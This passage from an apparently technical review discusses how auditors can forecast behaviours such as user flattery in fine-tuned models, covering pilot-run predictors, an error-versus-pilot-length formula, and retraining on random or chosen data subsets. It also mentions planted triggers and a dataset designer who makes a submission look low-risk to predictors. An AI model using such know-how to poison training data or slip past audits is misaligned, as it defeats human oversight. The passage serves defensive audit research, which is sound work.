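The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues is less of a problem when the forecast is about a specified behavior. If the auditor measures how often a model flatters its users, it doesn't matter whether the flattery comes from a planted trigger or an innocent pattern. The source does matter when the auditor looks for triggers without knowing what they do.

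### Short pilot runs

TuneAhead predicts the benchmark score a model will reach after fine-tuning, using a pilot run of the first 100 steps. A statistical model trained on past fine-tuning runs makes the prediction from ten measurements of the pilot run, such as how steadily the loss falls, and 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and share of near-duplicates.

Luo and colleagues used more than 1,300 runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested their predictions on 370 held-out runs. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1 percent of predictions were within 3 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and is closer to a behavior rate, the typical error was 2.17 points. With fewer past runs, the error on MMLU was 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B and 3.75 for the small Qwen2-0.5B. A pilot run took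 about eight minutes, but collecting 1,300 runs at three GPU-hours each would take about 3,900 GPU-hours.

These results are impressive for ordinary data, but nobody in the study was trying to mislead the predictor. Luo and colleagues say that TuneAhead should not be used as a safety filter.

If the data is shuffled, a 100-step pilot with batches of 32 trains a single model on a random subset of at most 3,200 examples, so it can miss any behavior that needs more data or more training.

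Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, ask how long a pilot should be. They divide the expected squared error of the best possible prediction into a floor, which would remain even after watching the whole run, and a part that shrinks as the pilot gets longer:

error after c steps ≈ floor + K·c^(−α).

Halving the second part takes a pilot twice as long if α is 1, and 16 times as long if α is 0.25. Repeating training 1,500 times for each task and pilot length revealed three kinds of task. For judging the sentiment of film reviews, the dataset's properties nearly determine the result before training begins. For school mathematics, the result becomes clear only late in training, so short pilots are unreliable. For tasks with very noisy data, the floor is so high that a longer pilot hardly helps.

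This is useful for planning, but the formula describes a well-behaved phase of training, and the study does not include an adversary. Luo and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the differences between repeated runs. If a behavior appears only late in training, short pilot runs could all give similar results because none has reached it.

### Choosing what to retrain on

Methods that need less compute can't supply the guarantee, but they could help an auditor decide how to divide retraining compute among submissions. Data2Behavior, which forecasts from hidden states without any training, and pilot-based predictors could rank submissions by apparent risk. The auditor could then train more subset models, or larger ones, for the submissions that look riskiest. Every submission would still need some models trained on random subsets, because a designer could learn to make a submission look low-risk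 to the predictors.

The search by Ilyas and colleagues is a good pattern for a single dataset. They used a formula to choose which images to remove, then retrained to check the choice. An auditor could run MAGIC on a few subset models, pick the examples that seem to increase flattery most, and train a new model on a subset that contains all of them. Scoring whole subsets, as GRASP does, might help where many examples overlap, but the method would first have to work for behaviors as well as benchmark scores.

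The auditor must keep these chosen subsets out of the forecast's average, because the sampling guarantee holds only for random ones. The auditor can still use a predictor that takes little compute by fixing it in advance, computing its average prediction over all subsets of the chosen size, and adding the average error found by retraining on random subsets. The resulting estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is bad.

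The predictor reduces the retraining needed for a guarantee by less than the standard error suggests. If the subset models' rates have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the predictor's errors have one of 0.05, the predictor gives the same standard error with a sixteenth as many models. But a guarantee for every dataset must allow for rare, large errors. With 1,000 models, a standard bound that uses the measured spread gives a margin of about 0.029 without the predictor and 0.025 with it. Neither figure includes the size gap.

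Chosen subsets are more useful for finding problems. If a model trained on one of them flatters its users, the auditor has direct evidence that part of the data can teach the behavior, even if the method that picked the subset is unreliable. If none of them produces a flattering model, the forecast still depends on the random subsets, because the designer may have written data that the search misses.
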